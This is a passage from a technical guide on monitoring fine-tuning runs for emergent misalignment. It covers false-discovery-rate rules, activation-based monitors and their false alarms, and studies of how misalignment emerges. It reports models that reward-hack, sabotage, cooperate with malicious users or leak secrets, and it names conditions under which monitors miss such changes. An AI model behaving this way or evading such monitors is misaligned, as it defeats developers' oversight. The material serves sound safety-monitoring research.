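The extra delay of two checkpoints assumes that the developer knows every baseline exactly. If the developer instead estimates each baseline from 20,000 answers (a million in total) and adds the earlier safety margin of three standard errors, the delay in the sycophancy example grows from about 5.2 checkpoints with one trait to 8.7 with fifty. There is still a 6.5% chance that at least one of the fifty true baselines lies above its margin. A margin of four standard errors reduces that chance to 0.2% but increases the delay to about 11 checkpoints.

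### When several traits move together

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is less strict when several traits show evidence of change. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted it to measures of evidence like these, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas apply it to the e-detectors at each checkpoint. The developer sorts the values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank *r* at which the value is at least

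K/(αr),

and reports the top *r* traits. The table shows a constructed example with fifty traits and an α of 0.0025. The other 45 values are below 300.

| Rank | Trait | E-detector value | Value required at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sycophancy | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Flattery | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | Agreement with false claims | 7,200 | 6,667 |
| 4 | Evasive advice | 5,600 | 5,000 |
| 5 | Risk-taking | 1,900 | 4,000 |

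Four is the largest rank at which a trait's value meets the threshold for that rank, so the developer reports the top four traits. These include sycophancy and flattery, even though their values miss the thresholds for their own ranks. The Bonferroni rule would report none of the four.

The proof uses the fact that each unchanged trait in a report of *r* traits adds 1/r to the false share. A trait is reported only if its value is at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/K times that value. Each unchanged trait has an expected value of at most B, and there are at most K such traits, so the expected false share is at most K · (α/K) · B = αB.

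In a simulation with 100 independent streams of normally distributed measurements, Dandapanthula and Ramdas shifted some of the streams by half a standard deviation and recorded how long each rule took to report 80% of the shifted streams. With ten shifted streams, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule took 85 observations on average and the Bonferroni rule took 104. With fifty, Benjamini–Hochberg took 77 and Bonferroni took 112. Separate charts that ignored the number of streams took 61 observations with ten shifted streams and 68 with fifty, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the other two rules.

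The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is faster than the Bonferroni rule but gives a weaker guarantee, because real changes make it easier for an unchanged trait to enter the report. At an α of 0.0025, the expected wait for the first false report is at least 400 checkpoints under either rule if nothing changes. If up to four traits really change, the Bonferroni rule still guarantees 400 checkpoints, but the Benjamini–Hochberg rule guarantees only 80.

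Some developers might pause a run only when five traits are flagged at once. If at most two traits really change, at least three of the five flags are false. The expected wait for such a pause is guaranteed to be at least 240 checkpoints under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule and at least 1,200 under the Bonferroni rule.

### Correlated traits

Sycophancy, flattery and agreement with false claims will probably rise and fall together, especially if a developer scores the same answers for all three. Neither e-detector rule requires independent traits or known correlations. Both proofs add up expected values, and correlations don't change the expected value of a sum. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which uses p-values, is guaranteed to work under every form of dependence only if the developer divides its error level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K for K traits, which is about 4.5 for fifty. *The e-Partitioning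 Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes another rule, eBH+, that also allows any dependence.

The guarantee requires each e-detector to remain valid given the earlier results for all traits, not only its own. Dandapanthula and Ramdas illustrate this with two streams, where the second always shows the next value of the first. A similar problem could arise if a developer scored each checkpoint's answers for flattery immediately but for sycophancy one checkpoint later. The flattery scores would partly reveal the next sycophancy score, and a developer who used them to time the report could exceed the error limit. The developer may still use past results. After flattery rises, for instance, they may place larger bets on sycophancy from the next checkpoint onward.

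Strong correlation between traits can make the Bonferroni rule stricter than necessary for limiting the FWER. Fifty perfectly correlated traits behave like one trait, so a threshold of 400 would be enough, but the rule still requires 20,000. The higher threshold does limit the PFER, since any false alarm would occur in all fifty traits at once.

Shared measurement errors are a more serious problem. If the developer switches judges, many measured rates may shift together even though the model hasn't changed. No correction for multiple traits prevents this false alarm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule makes it worse by lowering the threshold when many values rise. Testing a fixed reference model in every session, as Kaplan's results support, is therefore even more useful with fifty traits than with one.

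### One alarm for all traits

A developer who would pause the run for a change in any trait may not need to know immediately which one changed. A single global alarm can combine evidence from all the traits. Three simple statistics for this alarm are the largest deviation from baseline, the sum of the deviations, and the sum of their squares. The next table gives the probability of an alarm at one checkpoint for fifty independent traits, with each statistic's limits set to give an ARL of 370. The squared shifts, measured in standard errors, add up to 25 in every row.

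| Constructed change | Largest deviation | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait rises by 5 standard errors | 83% | 1% | 29% |
| 25 traits rise by 1 standard error | 3% | 70% | 29% |
| 13 traits rise and 12 fall by 1 standard error | 3% | 0.3% | 29% |

The largest deviation is best for detecting a change in one trait, and the sum is best for detecting a small change in the same direction across many traits. The sum can easily miss a change in one trait, as the overall rate did in Kaplan's preliminary run. The sum of squares has the same chance of an alarm in every row, because that chance depends only on the total of the squared shifts. It is the best choice when traits move in opposite directions or when a few traits rise by a moderate amount. For example, if five traits each rise by 2.2 standard errors, its chance of an alarm is 29%, compared with 17% for the largest deviation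 and 8% for the sum.

The same pattern appears in methods that accumulate evidence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared several of these methods with a common target ARL of 1,000 observations, using fifty streams and shifts of 0.4 standard deviations. When five streams changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule raised its first alarm after 44 observations on average. Sum-CUSUM, which adds up the CUSUM values of all the streams, took 37, and a mixture method by Xie and Siegmund, which assumes that only a small share of the streams has changed, took 34. When 25 streams changed, the delays were 27 observations for Benjamini–Hochberg, 8 for Sum-CUSUM and 9 for the mixture method. The change came at observation 101. Despite the similar ARL, the mixture method raised a false alarm before then in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other two.

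Halme and Koivunen spread a change of fixed total strength over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. The mixture method and two others designed for sparse changes were fastest when only one stream changed. A method that uses the James–Stein estimator, which pulls noisy estimates of the individual shifts closer together, improved as more streams changed. Since a developer rarely knows how many traits will move, Halme and Koivunen suggest running one method of each kind in parallel. Each would need a somewhat higher threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate the same.

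Correlations between traits complicate global alarms. If all the traits share some noise, their sum varies more than the formula for independent traits predicts. Halme and Koivunen note that a transformation can remove the correlations if the developer knows them or can estimate them accurately. Fifty traits have 1,225 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from a few baseline checkpoints. Testing one checkpoint repeatedly would reveal only the correlations in the testing noise.

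Dandapanthula and Ramdas also give a global alarm that works with any correlation between traits. It adds up the e-detector values and goes off when the sum reaches K/α, which is 20,000 in the constructed example. It never goes off later than a report from either trait-level rule using the same e-detectors. However, the largest values dominate the sum, so it usually benefits much less than Sum-CUSUM when many traits change.

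Wang and Ramdas suggest averaging the evidence within groups. As a middle course, a developer could sort the fifty traits into ten groups of five and average the e-detectors in each. The Bonferroni threshold for ten groups is 4,000. If only one trait in a group changes, its e-detector still has to reach about 20,000, as it would without groups. If all five change equally, each e-detector has to reach only 4,000. The developer learns which group has changed and can then retest its five traits with new prompts.

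### Fixing the list and its priorities

The number of traits in the threshold has to include every trait the developer could have reported. Suppose a developer follows fifty traits, picks the ten with the most suspicious results, and counts only those. The Bonferroni threshold would fall from 20,000 to 4,000, and the error guarantee would no longer hold. It would hold if the developer had chosen the ten traits before the run. Wang and Ramdas show that selection after seeing the data is valid if the developer multiplies α by the share of traits kept. Here that lowers α from 0.0025 to 0.0005, which brings the threshold back to 20,000.

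A developer can also give priority to the important traits without dropping the others. Wang and Ramdas allow the tester to multiply the evidence for each trait by a weight, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and add up to K. For example, a developer could give power-seeking and deception a weight of 10 each and the other 48 traits a weight of 0.625. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 2,000 for the two priority traits and 32,000 for the rest. At the evidence rate of the sycophancy example, the developer would detect a change about 1.2 checkpoints sooner in the priority traits and only 0.25 checkpoints later in the others. Because the added delay is so small, a developer with clear priorities should use weights.

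A developer may also want to add traits during a run. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, let the tester add and remove data streams during monitoring. Their method, SHEREF, requires a fixed maximum number of active streams, and the decision to add one must not depend on its future data. A developer with fifty traits could set the maximum at sixty, which delays detection by only about 0.1 checkpoints in the sycophancy example. If strange answers at one checkpoint lead the developer to add a trait, the new e-detector has to start with the next checkpoint, because those answers can't count as evidence of a change. Lee and colleagues also assume that the distributions before and after the change are known, which is harder to meet for a trait the developer has only just thought of.

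### Scheduled reviews and Bayesian rules

SHEREF limits the FDR at each fixed checkpoint, such as a review planned for checkpoint 20. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule but divides each e-detector value by the number of checkpoints so far. With fifty traits and a 10% limit, the required value at rank *r* is 500t/r at checkpoint *t*. At checkpoint 10, this is a quarter of the error-over-patience threshold, and at checkpoint 40 the two are equal.

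The lower threshold is safe only if the developer chooses the reporting time in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested SHEREF with a 5% limit on streams that never changed. It gave a false report in 0.15% of runs when they reported at observation 400, but in 5.9% when they reported at the first alarm. An older method by Gandy and Lau, which applies the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg rule to CUSUM charts, had an FDR of about 5% at each of three fixed times but 91% at the first alarm.

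Bayesian rules start from the probability that each trait has changed. According to Halme and Koivunen, a single threshold for all traits is enough to limit the FDR on average over the prior. If a developer reports only traits with a change probability of at least 90%, at most 10% of the reported changes should be false on average. A less strict version, the posterior LFDR rule, limits the average probability of no change across all reported traits. Suppose the limit is 5% and the four highest change probabilities are 99%, 97%, 90% and 88%. The average probability of no change is 4.7% for the top three traits and 6.5% for all four, so the developer reports three.

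Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the first report from six methods, using 100 independent streams, shifts of half a standard deviation and an error budget of 5% over 400 observations. The Bayesian methods used a prior that gave each stream a 50% chance of changing, on average around observation 100. The two middle columns cover runs where half the streams changed at observation 251. The last column covers runs where the changes followed the prior.

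| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, half change | True changes in first report | Delay under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-detector Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0 | 53 |
| E-detector Bonferroni | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.1 | 53 |
| Gandy–Lau | 91% | 82% | 0.6 | 16 |
| Gandy–Lau, adjusted for time | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 48 |
| MD-FDR (Bayesian) | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 49 |
| Posterior LFDR (Bayesian) | 95% | 92% | 0.1 | 26 |

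When the changes followed the prior, the posterior LFDR rule reported in about half the time of the e-detector rules, with an FDR of 3.8%, but almost all its first reports were false when the changes didn't follow the prior. The other Bayesian rule, MD-FDR, was much less sensitive because it requires far stronger evidence to report only a few traits. The e-detector rules are safer for a developer who has no reliable prior and will act on the first alarm.

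Dandapanthula and Ramdas gave all six methods the exact size of the shift, which a developer would rarely know, so reports in practice would probably come later. Even the best method named only two of the fifty changed streams on average in its first report, so a developer should respond to a first alarm by retesting all the traits, not just the ones in the report.

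## An activation monitor that triggers behavioral tests, and what its false alarms cost

All the charts so far need fresh answers from the model at every checkpoint, and a person or a program has to grade them. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a routine check that takes less work. Its monitor uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. The developer runs a behavioral test only when the prediction is too high.

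### From activations to a predicted misalignment rate

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers (3,584 or 4,096 in the models tested here). Nghiem and colleagues looked for directions in the space of these lists that correspond to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), sycophancy and confidence.

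For each trait, they wrote five standing instructions that ask the model to show it and five that ask for the opposite. They combined each instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activation at one layer, just before the model would begin its answer. This gives 150 activations with the trait and 150 against it. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, the trait direction is

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻)/‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖,

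where the double bars denote the length of the list as a vector. They extracted the directions once, from the model before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed.

At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts on subjects such as software design, loneliness and travel. It doesn't have to answer them. If h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k* and h̄₀ the average before fine-tuning, the drift along a trait direction is

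Δ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d/‖h̄₀‖.

A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drift values. Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model on 156 checkpoints from 12 fine-tuning runs. The fine-tuning data were insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture with some answers to harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems.

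Each checkpoint's label comes from its answers to 72 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 100 for alignment. Answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned. A checkpoint is labeled dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers exceeds 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

With one answer per question, these labels are noisy. By the binomial formula, a checkpoint with a true rate of 3% would have a 6.5% chance of being labeled dangerous, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a 14% chance of being labeled safe. The labels are more reliable for checkpoints whose true rates are far from the limit.

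The seven drift values can't be read as seven separate propensity series because the trait directions overlap. A single combination of them, mainly lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, accounts for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full one. A developer who wants to track sycophancy should therefore still test it directly.

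### Detection on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on three new datasets, with three runs per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run, or 468 checkpoints in total. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, and the monitor missed four of them (1.8%). It raised five false alarms on the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%.

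| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Main drift axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. With seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humor and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. The regression method also mattered, but the calibration data was little help in choosing one. On that data, gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, had almost the same accuracy as the random forest and ranked the checkpoints slightly better. But a developer who chose it would have had nearly six times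 as many false alarms as with the random forest.

Measured misalignment crossed 6% in 24 of the 36 runs. The monitor raised its first alarm before the crossing in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The median lead time was zero, so the monitor seldom gives advance warning, though it does reduce the number of behavioral tests.

### Harmless drift and recalibration

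Harmless fine-tuning can also move activations far. To test whether this would cause false alarms, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on two versions of stories about extreme sports, one reckless and one safety-conscious, with the same prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety-conscious version caused 72% as much drift as the reckless one. But the monitor predicted a misalignment rate of 3.4% at the end of those runs, compared with 16.3% for the reckless version, because the pattern of drift across the seven traits was different.

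False alarms were harder to avoid in long runs. During 626 steps of harmless instruction training, an alarm based only on the main drift axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues had to add a long harmless run to the calibration data and give the monitor the step number. With these changes, the main-axis monitor produced no false alarms in three models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints in Gemma 2 9B. The same type of monitor using all seven traits flagged 95% of the checkpoints in Llama.

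Other changes caused the monitor to miss real misalignment:

- When training updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Activations drifted almost fully within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.
- A random forest trained on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 2.5 14B. Training it on that model's own runs reduced the share to 16.4%.
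- When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibration did not produce a reliable one.

The calibration runs also have to include enough dangerous checkpoints. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful-advice data from calibration but added the extreme-sports runs, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in advice runs. Without the sports runs, it missed 68% of them. The 1.8% figure therefore applies to fine-tuning that resembles the calibration runs, and a developer should remeasure the error rates after changing the model or training method.

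### What a CUSUM could add

The monitor judges each checkpoint separately, like a Shewhart chart. A CUSUM on the predicted rate would accumulate evidence across checkpoints, but it would have helped little in these runs because the late alarms came only one checkpoint after the measured rate crossed the limit.

A CUSUM would help more with a small, lasting rise. Suppose the predicted rate averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, then rises to an average of 4%. With independent errors, the 6% limit would take about 44 checkpoints on average to raise an alarm. A CUSUM tuned to this rise, with the earlier threshold of 5.99, would take about three.

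*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports a similar advantage within a single answer. At the same false-alarm rate, and among the false passages it caught, a CUSUM with learned increments took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of the passage. A simpler detector that scored each token separately took 31. Some of that difference may come from the CUSUM's better scores rather than from accumulation.

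Prediction errors that persist through a run would make the CUSUM unreliable. After the safety-conscious sports training, Mistral 7B gave no misaligned answers, but the monitor predicted a rate of 4.25%, which caused no alarm because it was below the 6% limit. If the prediction stayed at that level, the CUSUM in the example would raise a false alarm at the third checkpoint. A developer would need many harmless runs to find out how large such errors are and how long they last.

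### From checkpoints to runs

Each run has 13 checkpoints, and the false-alarm rate is 2% per checkpoint. If the errors were independent, a safe run would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹³).

Errors within a run are unlikely to be independent. Neighboring checkpoints have similar activations, and the monitor uses the same 115 prompts each time, so whatever causes one error will probably cause more. For a given false-alarm rate per checkpoint, this clustering means that fewer runs have false alarms. In the extreme case, 2% of safe runs would have an alarm at every checkpoint and the other 98% would have none.

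Nghiem and colleagues also report that none of the 12 runs that stayed safe had a false alarm. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the limit, so they were in a sense early warnings. With only 12 safe runs, the true false-alarm rate in such runs could still be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence. These runs were also an easy test, because all used a dataset of number sequences that barely changed the models' activations.

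A larger set of run-level figures comes from monitoring agents in use. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied a model that held a secret while another agent pressed it to reveal it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored each response before the model wrote it. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of responses in harmless conversations. Conversations in which the model kept the secret had a median of 23 scored responses, so if errors were independent, the probe would have flagged at least one response in about 69% of them. The actual figure was 59%, only slightly lower, because false alarms clustered in the same conversations.

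Raghav then chose a stricter threshold that flagged only about one safe conversation in twenty. At that threshold the probe caught only 26% of leaking conversations, whereas it had caught 82% of leaking responses at the first threshold. Setting the stricter threshold on the probe's own training conversations did not work, because the probe then flagged 29% of safe conversations in the test set. For the same reason, a developer who wants to limit false alarms per run should set the threshold on safe runs that were not used to train the monitor.

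### Why most alarms may be false

Whether an alarm is likely to be true also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. If their share is π, the share of alarms that are true is

πS/(πS + (1 − π)f),

where S is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor detects and *f* is its false-alarm rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same formula to monitors of language-model agents.

In the held-out data, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous and 98% of the alarms were true. If only 1% were dangerous, with the same error rates, 33% of the alarms would be true. Across the confidence interval for the false-alarm rate alone, this figure ranges from 18% to 71%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks generally contain far more misuse than real deployments, so the precision they report is a poor guide to precision in practice.

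The results change again if the developer counts runs rather than individual alarms, because one dangerous run produces many true alarms. Suppose a developer does 1,000 runs of 13 checkpoints each, and 1% of all checkpoints are dangerous. If each dangerous run has nine dangerous checkpoints, as in the held-out data, about 14 runs are dangerous. The next table assumes that the monitor flags all of these runs and shows how the other figures depend on clustering.

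| False alarms per flagged safe run | Safe runs flagged | Flagged runs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (independent errors) | 23% | 6% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 18% |
| 13 (an alarm at every checkpoint) | 2% | 42% |

If errors were independent, only about one flagged run in 17 would be dangerous, even though one alarm in three is true. A developer who stopped every flagged run would stop more than 220 safe runs to catch 14 dangerous ones.

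### Following each alarm with a behavioral test

A behavioral test after each alarm avoids most of these losses. If the monitor costs *m* per checkpoint, the test costs *b* and the monitor flags a share *a* of checkpoints, the expected cost per checkpoint is

m + ab.

Nghiem and colleagues' behavioral test requires 72 generated answers of up to 600 tokens, each judged twice by GPT-4o. The monitor only processes 115 short prompts. Suppose it costs a tenth as much as the test. The 72-question test is too noisy to settle a borderline case, so suppose also that the developer follows each alarm with 360 new questions, which cost five times as much as the original 72. If answers are independent, this larger test would give the wrong result less than 1% of the time when the true rate is 3% or 10%.

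If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, the monitor flags 3% of all checkpoints. The expected effort per checkpoint is then 0.1 + 0.03 × 5, or about 0.25 times the effort of a 72-question test. If 10% are dangerous, the expected effort rises to about 0.68 times that of the test, mostly because more true alarms need to be confirmed.

*StepShield* (2026) examined a similar arrangement for agents, with free pattern matching followed by a language-model judge, and found savings of about 74%. The cost hardly depended on how common bad behavior was, because harmless steps caused most of the referrals to the judge. Raising the share of bad behavior from 1% to 20% increased the share of steps referred only from 25.1% to 26.9%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a misuse classifier that combined an activation probe with a language model and achieved most of the language model's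 performance at little more than the cost of the probe.

For training runs, calibration can require more tests than the monitor later saves. Each model needed 156 checkpoints with behavioral labels. At a saving of 0.75 tests per checkpoint, the monitor must run for about 208 checkpoints, or 16 runs, to save as many tests as the labels required. This doesn't include the compute used by the 12 calibration runs. The scheme therefore suits a developer who fine-tunes the same model many times, and is hard to justify for a single large run.

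The behavioral test has to provide information that the activation monitor doesn't. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), combining a probe with a monitor that uses more compute should help if their errors are uncorrelated enough. When Raghav required a text-based check of the same input to agree with the probe, the best combination caught 9 of 38 leaking conversations, while the probe alone caught 10. Generating answers to new questions is a more independent check. For a reasoning model, the test should also include answers with reasoning off, because Kaplan's activation monitor detected drift that did not show in the answers with reasoning on.

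Waiting for the monitor adds little delay compared with testing every checkpoint. The monitor was one checkpoint late in 4 of 24 runs, an average delay of 0.17 checkpoints per run. But the larger behavioral test will take longer to run, and training may pass several more checkpoints before the result arrives.

After a negative test result, the developer should keep monitoring the run and test again at the next alarm. In the four runs where the monitor was early, a behavioral test at the first alarm would probably have found a rate below 6%, but the rate crossed the limit one or two checkpoints later. The developer should also do some behavioral tests without an alarm, at least at the end of each run, because otherwise no one would discover that a monitor had stopped working.

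### Pauses, staff time and ignored alarms

Pausing a run can lose far more GPU time than testing it uses. A developer who pauses a 1,000-GPU run for an hour loses 1,000 GPU-hours, while Huang and Cai's tests of much smaller models took half a GPU-hour per checkpoint.

The developer can often save the flagged checkpoint and let training continue during the test. If the test confirms the alarm, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and loses the training done during the test; otherwise nothing is lost. When one alarm in three is true, continuing wastes about a third as much computing time during the tests as pausing at every alarm. Pausing is still sensible if the model could do harm during training, for example because it has access to real systems. After the test, the cost-based threshold from the Bayesian section can help the developer decide whether to stop the run.

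People also have to review the results. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and sends suspicious cases to staff. In Raghav's experiment, 24% of the flagged responses were real leaks, so a reviewer would have seen about three false alarms for each real leak. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends setting the false-alarm rate by how many cases reviewers can handle. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a team with 260 checkpoints a month, nearly all of them safe, would get about five false alarms a month.

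Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones. The best evidence comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show that the number of alerts caused the difference.

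*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue, too much work and repeated exposure to the same alert. Five alarms a month should not overload a training team. Repetition is a more plausible problem, because clustered errors can flag the same safe run repeatedly. The developer can group these alarms into a single case for staff, still run the behavioral test automatically after each alarm, and notify staff again only if the measured rate rises.

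## Fine-tuning runs that turn misaligned: how fast the change comes and whether it is real

After a behavioral test confirms an alarm, the developer must still find out whether the model's disposition changed or only the length, format or coherence of its answers. How much time they have to do this depends on how fast misalignment develops. Several studies have measured that speed across successive checkpoints, and their results differ.

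### Stopping in time

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned 12 open models on code with hidden security flaws and a matched copy of each on secure code. Both versions of each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The paper counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy.

Nearly every model had two training runs with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. The table shows the seven affected runs, each about 40 steps long. The last column gives the step at which a chart would raise an alarm if it needed three changed checkpoints. The paper gives the checkpoint interval as five steps, but all seven safe steps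 are multiples of four, so the table assumes an interval of four.

| Model and seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 100 | 8 | 93% | step 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 200 | 8 | 100% | step 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 200 | 36 | 99% | after the run |
| Qwen3-235B, 100 | 24 | 97% | step 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, 200 | 12 | 75% | step 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, 200 | 32 | 100% | after the run |
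| Llama 3.1 70B, 200 | 28 | 87% | step 40 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe step, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. A delay of three checkpoints means 8 to 12 steps, or up to 30% of the run. If checkpoints were five steps apart, the delay would be 10 to 15 steps. In three runs, the alarm would come at the last step or not at all. But a late alarm does little harm here, because returning to an earlier checkpoint loses only a dozen steps of training.

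Choosing that earlier checkpoint is harder. The researchers searched backward from the end of each run and treated the first checkpoint they reached with no significant difference (p ≥ 0.05) as safe. One noisy result late in a run could make the safe period look longer than it was. The test could also miss sizable changes. With its other seed, Llama 3.1 70B finished 0.99 points below its secure-code copy and counted as unaffected (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a gap of 1.02 points. An equivalence bound like Kaplan's would show how large a change each "safe" checkpoint could still contain.

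The researchers also gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out misalignment. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. The model had apparently changed before the ordinary test detected it. The results were more reassuring for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped version gave 45% misaligned answers when told to be evil, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%.

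Whether early stopping works also depends on the training data. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all became misaligned. For eleven of them, the last safe step was between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe step. A control chart that needs several checkpoints at this spacing could not have detected the change in time.

### Hallucination as an early warning

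If one harmful trait reliably appeared before another, a developer could use it as a warning of the second. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a pattern by testing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model every two steps during fine-tuning. They used medical and mathematical data, with clean, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of each. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (invented facts) and malice (intent to harm or manipulate).

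In the misaligned medical runs, hallucination began rising at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score was 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one. In mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60, but the malice score stayed near zero.

The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives the lead in medicine as about 18 to 22 checkpoints. The two onsets can't be that far apart, because malice began by step 16, the eighth checkpoint. The reported onsets are six or seven checkpoints apart, or 12 to 14 steps. The larger figure may be the gap between the peaks, but a developer needs to act before malice peaks. A chart that raised an alarm at the third changed checkpoint, step 6, would leave 8 to 10 steps before malice appeared.

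Hallucination rose in all four runs on misaligned data, and malice later rose in two of them. A rise in hallucination is therefore a good reason to test for malice more often, but a weak reason to stop a run. The rise may only mean that the model is learning wrong answers from its training data, which the developer could find out by reading the data.

Differences in scale can also make one trait appear to change before another. In a constructed example, hallucination rises steadily from 0 to 95 over 20 checkpoints while malice rises steadily from 0 to 40. Both start rising at the same time, but with an alarm limit of 10, hallucination reaches the limit at checkpoint 3 and malice at checkpoint 5. Comparing the checkpoints at which each trait reaches half its own peak removes this effect.

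The medical runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggest a different order. The paper also reports those models' results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a misconception. Of the six models with a last safe step for both tests, five declined in alignment first, and the sixth had the same last safe step for both. For Llama 3.1 70B, the last safe step was 2 for alignment and 32 for TruthfulQA. Repeating misconceptions is not the same as inventing facts, and one test may be more sensitive than the other. But the result is a good reason to chart malice directly instead of waiting for hallucination to rise.

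### Misalignment that begins with cheating

Reinforcement learning can give a clearer signal of when the change begins. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in production coding environments that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They dated the onset of hacking to the point where its success rate exceeded 2%. Several measures of misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, rose when hacking began.

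Such a low threshold is practical because a program can check for known hacks. Suppose a model hacks by chance in 0.1% of attempts and the developer examines 200 attempts per checkpoint. Exceeding 2% would take at least five hacks, which would happen less than once in 100,000 checkpoints. Misalignment scores are much noisier, so the onset of misalignment is harder to date.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about possible hacks, such as ending the program before the tests run. Misalignment rose along with the hacking rate, but only in runs where the model learned to hack.

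However, hacking did not always lead to misalignment. When Jose and Stastny added a training instruction that presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Other teams have trained open models that hacked reliably but showed little or inconsistent misalignment. A developer should therefore use the hacking rate to decide when to test for misalignment, rather than as a substitute for the test.

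### Abrupt or gradual

Turner and colleagues argued in 2025 that models switch sharply from aligned to misaligned. They worked with a deliberately minimal setup, a LoRA adapter of rank 1, which can change a layer in only one direction. To look for a turn in the adapter's path, they compared its weights *v* at step *t* with those five steps earlier and later:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

The cosine is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction.

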